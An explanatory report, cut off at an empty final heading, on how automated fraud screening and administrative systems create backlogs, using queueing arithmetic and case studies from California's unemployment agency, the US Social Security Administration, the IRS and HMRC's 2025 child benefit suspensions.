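# How automated systems create administrative backlogs, lockouts and cascading processing failures

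## What does it mean for automation to slow an organisation down?

Administrative automation means letting software do part of the work of handling cases, such as reading an application, comparing it with other records, working out an amount, or deciding whether a member of staff needs to look. Benefit agencies, tax offices, insurers, banks and payroll departments use it, mostly to finish more cases with the same number of people. The number of cases an organisation finishes in a given period is its throughput. Sometimes an automated system slows the organisation down: because of how the system works, throughput is lower than it would have been without it. The usual visible sign is a backlog, meaning unfinished cases beyond the number normally in progress. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, California's unemployment agency had a bank freeze 344,000 benefit debit cards over fraud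 concerns. The California State Auditor found that the agency had no plan for unfreezing the cards that belonged to legitimate claimants.

In a smaller case, on 14 April 2025, the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement, survivors' and disability benefits, began running an anti-fraud check on claims filed by telephone. The agency promised that the new tools would protect beneficiaries and "streamline the customer experience" (Social Security Administration, 2025). Staff had to pause each claim for up to three business days while the check ran. Less than four weeks later, in *Strengthening Identity Assurance*, the agency's deputy commissioner for operations, Evangelista (2025), asked the commissioner to end this hold. It had cut field offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25%, and the agency was finishing fewer retirement claims overall while new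 ones arrived in record numbers. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), the check marked fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims as potentially fraudulent, and two as probably fraudulent. The agency dropped the hold in May and kept a narrower version of the check.

A three-day delay does not by itself lower throughput, because after the first three days claims leave the hold as fast as they enter it. Throughput falls if the hold also takes up working time, for example because a technician has to stop work on a claim and return to it later. Evangelista's report of fewer finished claims suggests that the hold does take up working time. Most of the growth in the agency's backlog must have other causes, however. AARP, the US association for older people, reported 597,022 pending claims for retirement and survivors' benefits and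 Medicare in April, up from 364,277 the previous September, and the tool had been running for little more than two weeks when April ended.

### From wrong decisions to lost capacity

A wrong decision is a different kind of failure from a slowdown. When an agency denies a benefit to someone who is entitled to it, that person loses income, but the office's throughput barely changes, and its records show a case closed quickly. Such errors are common. According to *Workers Denied* (2025), from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a US workers' rights group, 9% to 19% of all unemployment benefit denials over ten years were improper.

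Errors start to affect throughput when correcting them takes up a noticeable share of staff hours. People respond to a wrong denial by telephoning, appealing, sending more documents or applying again. This return work often falls to the same staff who handle new cases. Suppose an office can finish 100 cases a day and receives 90. If one case in ten comes back once and takes as long the second time, the staff face 99 cases a day and have room for only one more, even though new applications have not increased.

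Automation makes this more likely because it repeats its mistakes. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) points out that an algorithm makes the identical decision across thousands of cases. If a rule is misread in a program, the error affects every case the program handles, rather than just one clerk's, and the appeals arrive together. But uniform errors also leave a pattern that an auditor can find and a programmer can correct in one go. Much depends on whether anyone finds it before the return work fills the office's spare hours.

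### One claim from intake to appeal

Cases pass through several stages, and work can pile up at each. California's unemployment insurance is a useful example because two public bodies examined the process after it was overwhelmed in 2020. The California State Auditor published *EDD's Poor Planning and Ineffective Management Left It Unprepared to Assist Californians* (2021), about the Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the programme. The Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), which advises the state legislature, published *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). Automation did not cause the 2020 surge, when Californians filed about 13 times as many claims in April as they had in April 2019.

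A claim begins at intake, where the claimant files online, by telephone or on paper. Anything the office has not opened or answered accumulates at this stage. Early in the surge, the department's call centre answered fewer than 1% of calls, and each field office held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail.

Software then compares the claim with other agencies' records. If everything matches, the system files the claim without human involvement. If not, it automatically flags the claim for checking. A driving licence that shows a middle initial instead of the full middle name can be enough to trigger a flag. Between March and September 2020, the system failed to file 4.7 million of 9.9 million online claims (48%) automatically. This was an improvement on the period before the surge, when about 70% had needed staff. But at April's volume, 48% of the claims would still have been about nine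 times the old manual workload.

Many flagged claims go on hold, which creates a backlog of unpaid claims and outstanding requests for documents. The department posts a letter to the claimant and waits for a reply. During the pandemic, some of those replies must have been sitting in the unopened mail. The department nevertheless disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, almost all because claimants had not sent identity documents in time or staff had not processed them. The backlog at intake had therefore led to wrong decisions later in the process.

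At the next stage, human review, the backlog consists of escalations, which are cases that an automated system passes to a person to decide. According to LAO, a team that the governor appointed in July 2020 concluded that the department was sending more claims to manual processing than it could handle.

Claims for this benefit still need processing after payment starts. Every two weeks claimants must certify that they are still eligible, and a wage figure that disagrees with the original application sends the claim back to staff. By September 2020, these continuing claims made up most of the work that the department had left unresolved for more than 21 days.

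Appeals form the last queue. Claimants and employers in California file roughly 200,000 a year, and judges overturn about half of the department's decisions when workers appeal. In most years, therefore, between 5% and 10% of all applicants are first denied and then approved, so the state handles their cases at least twice. Appeals can also stall. Stewart lists five ways a challenge to an automated decision can fail: the person gets no reason, gets a reason without the evidence behind it, has evidence but no body to hear it, reaches a body without clear standards, or wins but sees no correction. In Stewart's collection of 168 legal cases, 17 of the 28 in which the challenger had no access to evidence were still open, against 31 of the 140 with some access. Long disputes remain work for somebody, but cases that reach court are hardly typical, and the comparison cannot show that missing evidence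 caused the delay.

The size of a backlog depends heavily on what is counted. In December 2020 the department's public dashboard showed a backlog of about 685,700 claims older than 21 days. The California State Auditor had the department recalculate and found that only about 17,500 of these claims needed action from the department before it could pay. Another 345,700 were waiting for the claimant to certify, and most of the rest needed work unrelated to issuing a payment, such as checking for an overpayment. A month later the department shortened the time claimants had to certify, and more than 250,000 claims dropped out of the published backlog. The 17,500 figure is the better measure of people waiting on the department, but it leaves out much of the work ahead, because the department had sped up payments partly by postponing eligibility decisions that it would still have to make.

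Automation that reduces work at one stage can also add work at another. In October 2020 the department brought in ID.me, an online identity check, and the share of new online claims that needed no staff rose from about 57% to more than 90%. But in the first eight weeks, just under 144,000 people, about 20% of the claimants whom ID.me estimated to be legitimate, could not get through the check. They had to file by telephone or on paper, which takes staff longer.

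### Arrivals, capacity and waiting time

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers a way to analyse these piles. The arrival rate is the number of cases that reach a stage in a given period. Capacity is the most cases, or hours of work, that staff and systems can handle in that period. Utilisation is arriving work divided by capacity. If reviewers receive 40 flagged cases a day and each case takes an hour and a half, 60 hours of work arrive daily. Eight reviewers working seven and a half hours each can do exactly 60 hours of work, so their utilisation is 100%.

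Headcount can be a poor guide to capacity. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of offices that use AI, counts only the attention of the scarcest group as capacity. This group is often senior reviewers or the few specialists who take escalations. California's experience fits this. The department quadrupled its call centre staff to more than 5,600, but the new staff were often unable to help callers. It also had its most experienced claims processors train recruits, which left those processors too little time to resolve claims.

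Little's law connects the size of a queue with the time that cases spend in it:

cases in progress = arrival rate × average time in the system

The law follows from adding up the days that cases spend in an office over a year in two ways. One is to multiply the number of cases by their average stay, and the other is to multiply the number of days by the average number of cases present. Both give the same total, and dividing it by the number of days yields the law. John Little generally gets the credit for the first formal proof, and later work extended the result to more general queues, as the textbook chapter *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory* recounts. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, recommend the average stay and the average number present to managers as important measurements of a service. The law gives a rough size for the Social Security hold. More than 110,000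 telephone claims in about a month is about 5,000 each working day. With each claim held for up to three days, as many as 15,000 would have been in the hold at any moment.

Little's law does not predict how long the stay will be. For that, the simplest formula is:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

The table applies it to an office that can finish 100 cases a day.

| Arrivals per day | Utilisation | Average time in the system | Average cases in progress |
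|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 0.05 day | 4 |
| 90 | 90% | 0.1 day | 9 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 day | 99 |
| 105 | 105% | no stable average | backlog grows by 5 every day |

Going from 80 to 90 arrivals a day doubles the average time, and going from 90 to 99 multiplies it by ten. This happens because cases arrive unevenly. Staff cannot save unused time from quiet hours for when several cases arrive together, so the office needs spare capacity to work through each bunch. At 99 arrivals, it has room for only one extra case a day. At 105, the backlog grows by five cases a day for as long as arrivals stay above capacity, and after 20 working days it reaches 100 cases, a full day's work.

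The formula assumes a single server that takes one case at a time, arrivals that come at random and independently of one another, and handling times that vary at random, with most short and a few long. It also assumes a steady state, in which the office has run under the same conditions long enough for the averages to settle. Real offices break all of these assumptions. At the same utilisation, cases wait less when several reviewers share one queue, and longer when the spread of easy and very hard cases is wider. Near full capacity, the averages settle slowly. An office that starts empty and receives 99 cases a day would need many months to reach its average, and its managers could easily mistake the early figures for normal ones. The exact numbers in the table therefore do not apply to a benefits agency, but the steep rise near 100% and the steady growth above it do.

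### Four routes to overload

Automation can push a stage towards or past its limit by raising arrivals or by lowering capacity. A screening system may flag more cases than the reviewers can clear. When precision, the share of flagged cases that really have the problem, is low, reviewers spend most of their time on false positives, cases that turn out to be in order. Return work adds arrivals from inside the organisation. Bartolucci and Vivo treat it as a feedback stream, which can worsen congestion even when the number of new cases stays the same. Automation can lower capacity when an organisation loses its fallback, the manual or simpler process that staff use when the automated one stops. If the organisation no longer has the people or the knowledge to run the fallback, a single fault takes capacity close to zero while cases keep arriving. Software can also draft letters, decisions or computer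 code in seconds, so drafts can arrive faster than the people who must check them can read.

The same arithmetic explains how automation can help so much. Software that takes nine cases a day off the staff in the 99-arrival office cuts the average time from a day to a tenth of a day. Official figures also show large gains. The US Department of Veterans Affairs reports that its average disability claim now takes 80.7 days, down from 141.5, and MeriTalk reports that officials credit wider use of automation. However, employees interviewed for *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) said that an automated tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

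## Why can fraud flags freeze more cases than staff can clear?

When fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate detector flags more honest claims than fraudulent ones. Suppose 1% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of the fraud but wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. It flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so only about 15% of the 5,850 flagged claims are fraudulent. Ten reviewers who each clear 20 cases a day need about 29 working days to get through them. If 100,000 claims arrive every month, the reviewers clear only about 4,200 of the 5,850 new flags, and the backlog grows by about 1,650 a month.

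The base rate is the share of claims that are fraudulent. The table compares three base rates, with the same detector and the same ten reviewers.

| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Correct flags | False positives | Precision | Working days to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% | 68 |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 29 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% | 25 |

Fraud falls by nine-tenths between the last two rows, but the reviewers' work falls by only about an eighth, because nearly all of it is checking honest claims. An organisation in this position can shorten the queue most by flagging fewer of those claims. If the detector wrongly flagged 2.5% of honest claims instead of 5%, the reviewers in the middle row would finish in 17 days.

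A fraud flag delays payment only if the office also decides to stop paying until a reviewer has looked at the claim. If reviewers take the 5,850 cases in random order, the average case waits about three weeks. LAO puts California's average unemployment benefit at about $330 a week. At that rate, a hold would temporarily keep about $4.8 million from honest claimants. If payments continued during the check, honest claimants would be paid without delay, but the office would pay about $870,000 on fraudulent claims before reviewers reached them. The two sums are not directly comparable, because honest claimants eventually receive their money, while the office may never recover what it paid on fraudulent claims.

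Holds also create more work for reviewers, which slows the checks. If calls from people whose payments have stopped take up a quarter of the reviewers' time, the 29 days become 39. Every hold then lasts longer, which gives people more reason to call.

### Too few reviewers in California

In 2020, the department that runs California's unemployment insurance had too few reviewers, both when it paid suspicious claims until staff stopped them and when it froze them until staff cleared them. Until late July, it kept paying many suspicious claims while two staff members worked through a daily list, stopping payments by hand. The California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021) examined the lists for six days in April, May and June. Each held more than 1,000 claims, so the two staff members would have had less than a minute per claim in an eight-hour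 day.

Another check compared claims with employers' records to find people drawing benefits while earning wages. It produced more than 840,000 matches between March and November 2020, of which staff reviewed 113,000. At that pace, the remaining matches would have taken almost five years to review. The process ran entirely on paper, and in late November staff were still working through documents from August. Payments on these claims continued until staff reached them.

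The department also accidentally tested paying claimants during a check. From April to August 2020 it waived certain identity holds because managers wrongly believed that other safeguards would still stop the payments. The department paid about $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims whose owners it could not identify afterwards, and $490 million on 93,000 claims whose owners it later confirmed. More than half of the claims were legitimate, but two-thirds of the money went to people the department could not identify. Most of the unidentified claimants received only a lump sum for past weeks. One person who filed in August and reported losing work in February received almost $22,000. Paying during a check is much less risky if the department pays one week's benefit at a time.

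In late July the department automated the stop. Staffing no longer limited how many claims it could hold, but it still needed staff to release legitimate ones.

Accounts proved easier to freeze than to release. The department paid benefits onto Bank of America debit cards, and in September the bank sent it a list of more than 309,000 accounts that looked fraudulent. The department agreed with the bank on about 271,000, added 73,000 of its own, and directed the bank to freeze all 344,000. Unlike a hold on a claim, the freeze stopped cardholders from spending money they had already received. In early October, after an outcry from legitimate claimants, the department asked the bank to unfreeze every account. The bank refused, citing its duty under federal law to prevent fraud, and would release an account only after the department had verified the claimant.

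The freeze took a few days. By 10 December, eleven weeks later, the department had verified about 7,500 people. At that pace it would have needed nearly ten years for all 344,000 accounts, and two years just for the 72,000 that an outside consultant had judged low-risk. It also did not know how much work remained, because it kept no central record of which accounts the bank had frozen. In its reply to the audit, the Employment Development Department (2021) reported that it had since set up a tracking tool with deadlines for each review.

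### The suspension of 1.4 million claims

In December 2020 a contractor screened 9.7 million claims for California's Employment Development Department (EDD) and flagged 1.4 million as high-risk. The department suspended these claims around 1 January 2021 but only began notifying the claimants on 6 January, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021). It already had a backlog of more than 800,000 claims, at least half of them awaiting information from claimants. The local broadcaster ABC10 reported in *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* that the rush to verify was causing further delays.

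The department directed 1.1 million of these people to prove their identity, in most cases through the online check ID.me. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* gives the position six weeks after the first notices:

| Status on 18 February 2021 | Claimants |
|---|---|
| Had verified their identity | 409,000 |
| Had not opened the email | 454,000 |
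| Had started but not finished | 10,000 |
| Had given up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

The groups add up to slightly more than 1 million, so they leave out some of the 1.1 million people. Even so, an online check can greatly increase the capacity to release claims. In six weeks, 409,000 people verified themselves, compared with 7,500 in eleven weeks under the manual process. But an online check clears only people who know about it and can complete it.

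LAO later found that 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims were legitimate, and that these claimants went without payments for several weeks. At least 55% of the flags were therefore false positives. By that count, around 190,000 legitimate claimants had still not verified themselves in mid-February. Many of them had probably not opened the email.

The precision of the screening is uncertain because nobody knows how many of the other 500,000 claims were fraudulent. It was about 45% if all of them were, and about 6% if only the 67,000 known or suspected cases were. The department tended to treat silence as evidence of fraud, reasoning that impostors often cannot produce documents. That is reasonable for some of the silent claimants, but legitimate claimants may not have responded because they had found a job, used up their benefits or missed the message.

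### A hold on every telephone claim

California stopped payment on the claims it had flagged. The US Social Security Administration's three-day hold of April 2025, described in the previous section, delayed every telephone claim for retirement, survivors' or family benefits before anyone knew whether it was suspicious. The check flagged fewer than 1% of these claims.

A uniform hold delays everyone who applies, however few claims are flagged. Holding each of the roughly 110,000 claims for three days adds up to as much as 330,000 days of waiting, while holding only the flagged claims for three days would have added at most 3,300. Even a detector that never flagged an honest claim would not have helped, because every claim would still have been held until its result came back. The delay would have been much shorter if staff had kept working on each claim during the check and stopped only if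 it was flagged. The three-day check would often have finished before the usual work did, since the agency had more than 140,000 retirement claims that were over 60 days old, according to Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none*.

The agency first applied the check to all telephone claims, then exempted disability claims after staff objected. An internal document from May, quoted by Government Executive, described the result of the remaining hold as a "degradation of public service" and noted that the flagged cases had revealed no significant fraud. When the agency dropped the hold, a spokesperson said it would refine the algorithm to flag only the claims most likely to be fraudulent.

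Leland Dudek, a former acting commissioner who was by then an adviser at the agency, responded that the agency had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days. But that figure covered every transaction involving direct deposit, including requests to change the bank account that receives an existing benefit. Such requests may well be fraudulent more often than new retirement claims, because a thief can redirect an existing payment without getting a new claim approved. The number is also doubtful. Nextgov/FCW reported that the agency had flagged about 20,000 Social Security numbers after telephone requests failed a security measure. Up to 72% of those people did not try again, which the agency took as a strong sign that many attempts were not legitimate. As in California, some of those who did not try again may have been genuine beneficiaries who gave up.

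### Identity-theft filters on US tax refunds

Both of those episodes began in a hurry, but the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) screens tax returns for identity theft every year and has had time to adjust its methods. In the 2025 filing season it used 76 filters, which compare returns with the characteristics of known and suspected identity theft. When a filter flags a return, the IRS generally holds the refund and first tries to confirm the return from its own data. If that fails, it sends a letter asking the taxpayer to verify their identity and the return online, by telephone, in person or by post. In 2023 and 2024 the IRS took an average of 13 days to finish processing a return after the taxpayer had completed this verification, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention* (2026). The report did not measure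 how long taxpayers needed to complete it.

More than half of the returns that the filters flag are legitimate. The share averaged 59% from 2018 to 2022, and was 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. In 2024, the filters flagged 2.4 million legitimate returns, which was only 1.4% of all returns filed that year. Legitimate returns account for most of the flags because the filters screen so many of them.

The other 48% include many returns that nobody had shown to be either legitimate or fraudulent by the end of 2024. By then, the IRS had confirmed identity theft in 185,000, or 4%, of the about 4.4 million returns it flagged that year.

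Widening a fraud filter can flag many more legitimate cases. For 2024, the IRS removed an exclusion that had kept a certain group of returns out of some filters, after it noticed more fraud among them. The number of flagged returns in this group rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. The additional 185,000 flags therefore included about 114,000 legitimate returns. These figures date from early 2025, when the IRS was still reviewing some of the returns, but they suggest that fewer than 40% of the added flags were correct, compared with 50% for the group as a whole. An organisation deciding whether to widen a filter needs to know the figure for the added cases.

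The newest figures come from the *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers. Between 1 January and 18 April 2026, the filters flagged 2.6 million returns, up from 2.3 million a year earlier. Taxpayers verified 887,000 of them, and the IRS released another 269,000 using its own records. It confirmed identity theft in 59,000. By mid-April, at least 44% of the flags had proved to be false positives, and nearly 1.4 million returns were still unresolved.

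Much of this queue is waiting for taxpayers to act, and the IRS makes that difficult. It sends one letter and does not follow up. Many taxpayers in a study described in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Potentially Legitimate Taxpayers Not Receiving Their Refunds* (2024) reported that they never received the letter. About 1.5 million requests were still unanswered when the 2025 filing season closed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of IRS Refunds Stuck in Backlog Over ID Theft Concerns*. Taxpayers who try to respond by phone may not get through. During the 2026 season, the telephone line for verifying a return received 2.4 million calls, some of them presumably repeated attempts, and staff answered 19%. Callers who reached a person waited 20 minutes on average.

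A taxpayer who passes the identity check can still face separate fraud filters, which hold the return again while the IRS compares the income and tax withheld with employers' records. In the 2026 season, about 1.1 million taxpayers whose returns were suspended for any reason, including simple errors, received their refunds later than normal, after an average wait of about five and a half weeks.

In 2026, the IRS improved most clearly at releasing flagged returns without contacting anyone. It released more than ten times as many this way as the 24,000 it had released by the same point in 2025. Each release spares the taxpayer a wait and the IRS a telephone call. Taxpayers still had to verify more returns than in 2025, because the filters had flagged 300,000 more.

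### Freezing payments or giving notice

Agencies can lose billions of dollars by paying claims too easily. Between March and December 2020, California's unemployment agency paid out $111 billion in benefits, including about $10.4 billion on claims that it later considered possibly fraudulent. The California State Auditor thought it highly unlikely that the agency would recover much of this money. By 10 December, the agency's investigators had opened more than 250 criminal cases over pandemic claims, with estimated losses of just over $30 million, or about 0.3% of the $10.4 billion. The auditor estimated that the agency's checks had meanwhile stopped about $12.8 billion in payments on suspicious claims.

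Undetected fraud also creates work. When an impostor collects benefits, the person whose identity they used may receive a tax bill or a demand for repayment, and staff have to investigate and correct the record. In spring 2026, more than 500,000 people were waiting in a separate IRS queue for those whose identities someone else had used to file a return, and a case took about 20 months on average. IRS managers told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration that verifying a legitimate return is less of a burden than recovering from a fraudulent one. That is surely true for any one taxpayer, but most people whom the filters stop would never have had a fraudulent return filed in their name, so the argument for the filters also depends on how many thefts they prevent. The IRS credits the filters with protecting $7 billion in 2024 and most of 2025.

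California's losses do not justify treating every claim the same way, because the base rate of fraud differed so much between programmes. Most of the suspected fraud occurred in temporary federal programmes, which lacked the basic safeguards of the state's regular scheme. According to LAO, state officials suspected fraud in $18.7 billion of about $146 billion in federal benefits, or 13%. For regular state benefits, the figure was $1.3 billion of $35 billion, or about 4%. LAO considers even this too high, because the department counted claimants who did not answer its identity request as fraudulent. An alternative estimate of $100 million would make it 0.3%. These are shares of money, and the shares of claims may differ, but the federal programmes resemble the top row of the earlier table, where two flags in three are correct, and the state scheme may have been closer to the bottom rows.

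In January 2021 the Legislative Analyst's Office suggested that, instead of suspending claims without warning, the department could have told claimants about the flag and given them three weeks to verify their identity. The department's reform plan already required it to weigh the side effects of anti-fraud measures on claimants, and the department had marked that item as complete. California was not alone in suspending payments before asking questions, as the British child benefit suspensions show.

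A grace period would have cost money too. If all 500,000 claims that nobody confirmed as legitimate were fraudulent and still drawing benefits, three more weeks of payments at $330 a week would have cost about $500 million. A temporary federal supplement of $300 a week would have nearly doubled that. The true cost would have been lower, because some of these claims were probably legitimate and others were no longer active. On the same assumptions, suspending claims immediately kept about $600 million, before the supplement, from 600,000 people who were entitled to it. The department also had to restore those people's claims, which it would not have had to do for anyone who verified during a grace period. But a grace period would not have reduced the number of people who had to verify, so the system could still have become congested unless the department had also limited how many claims it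 flagged at once.

Giving notice makes the most sense when money leaves in small regular payments and many of the flags are likely to be wrong, as in the January suspension. The case for notice is weaker for the debit cards the bank froze in September, since a thief who received a warning could have emptied the card the same day. It is also weaker for the large backdated payments the department had released during the summer.

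In its later review, LAO proposed 30 days' notice instead of three weeks. The department had extended its deadline to 30 days in January 2021, as ABC10 reported, but only after stopping the payments.

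## How did a successful pilot turn into a mass suspension of child benefit?

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. In autumn 2025, after a successful pilot the year before, it stopped payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. Most of them still lived in the UK and were entitled to the money. In *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, traces the programme from the pilot to its relaunch in March 2026.

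With some exceptions, claimants must live in the UK. HMRC checks this when they apply, but it may not hear from them again until the child turns 16, so payments to a family that has emigrated can continue for years. HMRC estimates that it overpaid £270 million in child benefit in 2024–25, or 2% of spending, and unreported moves abroad are one of the main causes. In 2021 it began talks with the Home Office, the interior ministry, about using travel records to find these families. The law that lets the two departments share data requires a pilot first.

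### The 2024 pilot

The pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC gave the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. HMRC knew that travel records alone could not show where someone lived. Before HMRC contacted anyone, its experienced compliance staff searched payroll data for signs that each claimant was still working in the UK. This check removed 527 matches, or 12%, and simpler checks removed another 79.

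HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries. For each one, it immediately stopped the payments and asked the claimant to prove that they lived in the UK. It eventually found 61% of these claims ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit checks. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. It projected that the full programme would save £366 million over five years and return about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government usually expects.

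The pilot had looked even more successful at first. Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* gives an early count of only 933 eligible claimants out of 3,656, which made nearly three-quarters ineligible. The final count was 1,411. HMRC ended payments to anyone who did not reply, and some of them presumably proved their eligibility later.

### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC planned to staff the rollout with people from tax credits, an older benefit that had just closed, because they had compliance experience. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. Checking payroll records takes judgement, since a company pension or a director's salary can look like a job in the UK. HMRC considered this too difficult for new staff, and at a workshop in May 2025 it moved the check from the start of the process to the end.

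As a result, HMRC would stop payments to a claimant with an ordinary British job, send a letter, and read the documents sent back before anyone checked the payroll record that could have settled the matter. When HMRC later ran a simplified payroll check on the open enquiries, it cleared 5,327 claimants, 22% of everyone it had suspended.

HMRC also lengthened the letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Some people who move to these countries can keep child benefit under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. The new letter had 14 pages, up from six, and over 70 questions. A longer form gives claimants more reasons to call and staff more to read. HMRC sent it to everyone whose recorded trip was to one of these countries, including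 British citizens who had been on holiday. HMRC believes they made up most of the claimants. It had not tested the letter or shown it to its own customer service specialists.

The remaining change was an accident. The Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months, which the data-sharing agreement allowed but nobody at HMRC had planned. HMRC didn't notice until after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants matched was about the same as in the pilot. This similarity is hard to explain, since a search five times as long should find more absences. Monitoring the match rate is also not enough, because it can stay the same while the kind of case changes. The longer search brought in older trips, for which claimants had to find older evidence, and even absences from before the child was born.

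HMRC stresses that its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. But without the payroll check, those staff had little evidence of where a claimant lived besides the travel match.

An internal audit in December 2025 found that no senior official had been responsible for the programme and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the changes. The cross-government board that had approved the data sharing did not know about the new letter or the missing payroll check. Its remit covered the data, and HMRC regarded both changes as internal matters.

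### Why travel data miss some returns

The Home Office's records come mainly from passenger details that airlines and other operators send before a journey, so they include people who booked a flight but did not board it. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a mother who stayed behind because her child had a seizure at the departure gate. The UK does not collect border-control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold its records of people arriving, so HMRC could not easily check whether a passenger had left or come back.

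The pilot and the first rollout also used only flight data. Someone who flew out and returned by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared never to have come home. The same happened to people in Northern Ireland who flew home through Dublin, because there are no passport checks on the land border with Ireland. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy for a short break and returned through Dublin, which is often cheaper. HMRC wrote to tell her it had no record of her return. Of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland who received enquiries, 744 (90%) were eligible, according to HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026).

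Other errors are harder to explain. A father from Staines-upon-Thames lost his payments in October 2025 because of a five-day family holiday in Vienna two years earlier, even though the family had flown both ways through Heathrow.

HMRC knew about some of these gaps before the pilot, and the payroll check was its main protection against them. The check cannot help people who are self-employed or living on benefits, because payroll data do not cover them.

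### Enquiries opened faster than they closed

The National Audit Office published weekly figures for the rollout. In the table, the number of closed enquiries is approximated from the weekly change in open enquiries.

| Week beginning (2025) | Enquiries opened | Enquiries closed | Open enquiries | Calls handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 268 | 50 | 1,755 | 141 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 310 | 5,252 | 403 |
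| 6 October | 4,024 | 190 | 12,507 | 1,486 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 320 | 21,769 | 2,798 |
| 3 November | 0 | 4,990 | 15,015 | 2,803 |

HMRC opened about 85 enquiries a week during the pilot. In each of the three weeks from 6 October, it opened more than in the entire pilot.

HMRC closed few enquiries in September and October, partly because claimants had a month to reply and partly because staff were falling behind. By the week of 20 October, about 3,400 enquiries were at least a month old, and HMRC had closed only about 1,700 of any age. So at least half of the older enquiries were still open, and in most of those cases the claimant was still without payments.

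The rollout had started slowly, with 200 to 400 new enquiries a week until mid-September, but HMRC did not wait for the results before scaling up. When it began to expand, it had closed about 240 of its first 2,000 enquiries, too few to show how many of the people whose payments it was suspending were eligible.

The rise in calls was an earlier sign of the problem. HMRC handled four calls a week for every 100 open enquiries in mid-September and 13 by the start of October. Complaints about child benefit had not risen when HMRC recognised, around the middle of October, that something was wrong. It then opened 5,240 more enquiries in the week of 20 October, its highest weekly total, before stopping at the end of the month. By February it had handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout, almost one for every claimant whose benefit it had suspended.

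### How many suspended claims were in order?

Estimates of the error rate changed dramatically over the winter. Marks gave these corrected figures in September 2026:

| Month | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
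| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

Early press reports suggested that very few people on the list had been claiming wrongly. The Detail reported HMRC figures showing that more than 17,000 claimants were legitimate and only 4.3% had been claiming incorrectly. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), from a January hearing, Marks gave almost the same figures, with 17,048 claimants eligible, just under 5% ineligible and 5,600 enquiries still open.

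Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains that the number of eligible claimants was too high because recording errors led HMRC to count some cases that it had assessed but never opened as enquiries. The ineligible share was too low because people who live in the UK tend to reply quickly, while people who have emigrated often do not reply. HMRC decided most of the ineligible cases in January and February. Marks had correctly told the MPs to expect a final share of 30% to 50%. An internal HMRC report from mid-November, which The Detail obtained, had still predicted 64%.

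As of April 2026, the National Audit Office put the ineligible share at 38% of all 23,794 cases, with 59% found eligible and 3% still open. In a press summary, the office mentioned "over 8000" eligible claimants whose payments had stopped without warning. That figure appears to leave out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared. Including them brings the total to about 14,200.

HMRC may still be wrong about some of the cases it judged ineligible. That group shrank from 9,600 to 9,300 between February and July as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider and supplied more evidence.

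The National Audit Office compared the rollout with the pilot by counting every match that HMRC had investigated, including those that the payroll check cleared. On this basis, 54% of matches in the pilot were ineligible, against 38% in the rollout. Because both figures include the cleared matches, the later timing of the check cannot explain the gap.

HMRC attributes the difference from the pilot to a concession it made in late October, when it began letting claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made the checks easier to pass. But easier checks would explain the whole difference only if HMRC had wrongly cleared about 3,800 people, more than a quarter of everyone it cleared. The five-year search probably accounts for some of the difference, because it created more chances for a return journey to be missing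 from the travel records.

### The repair and the relaunch

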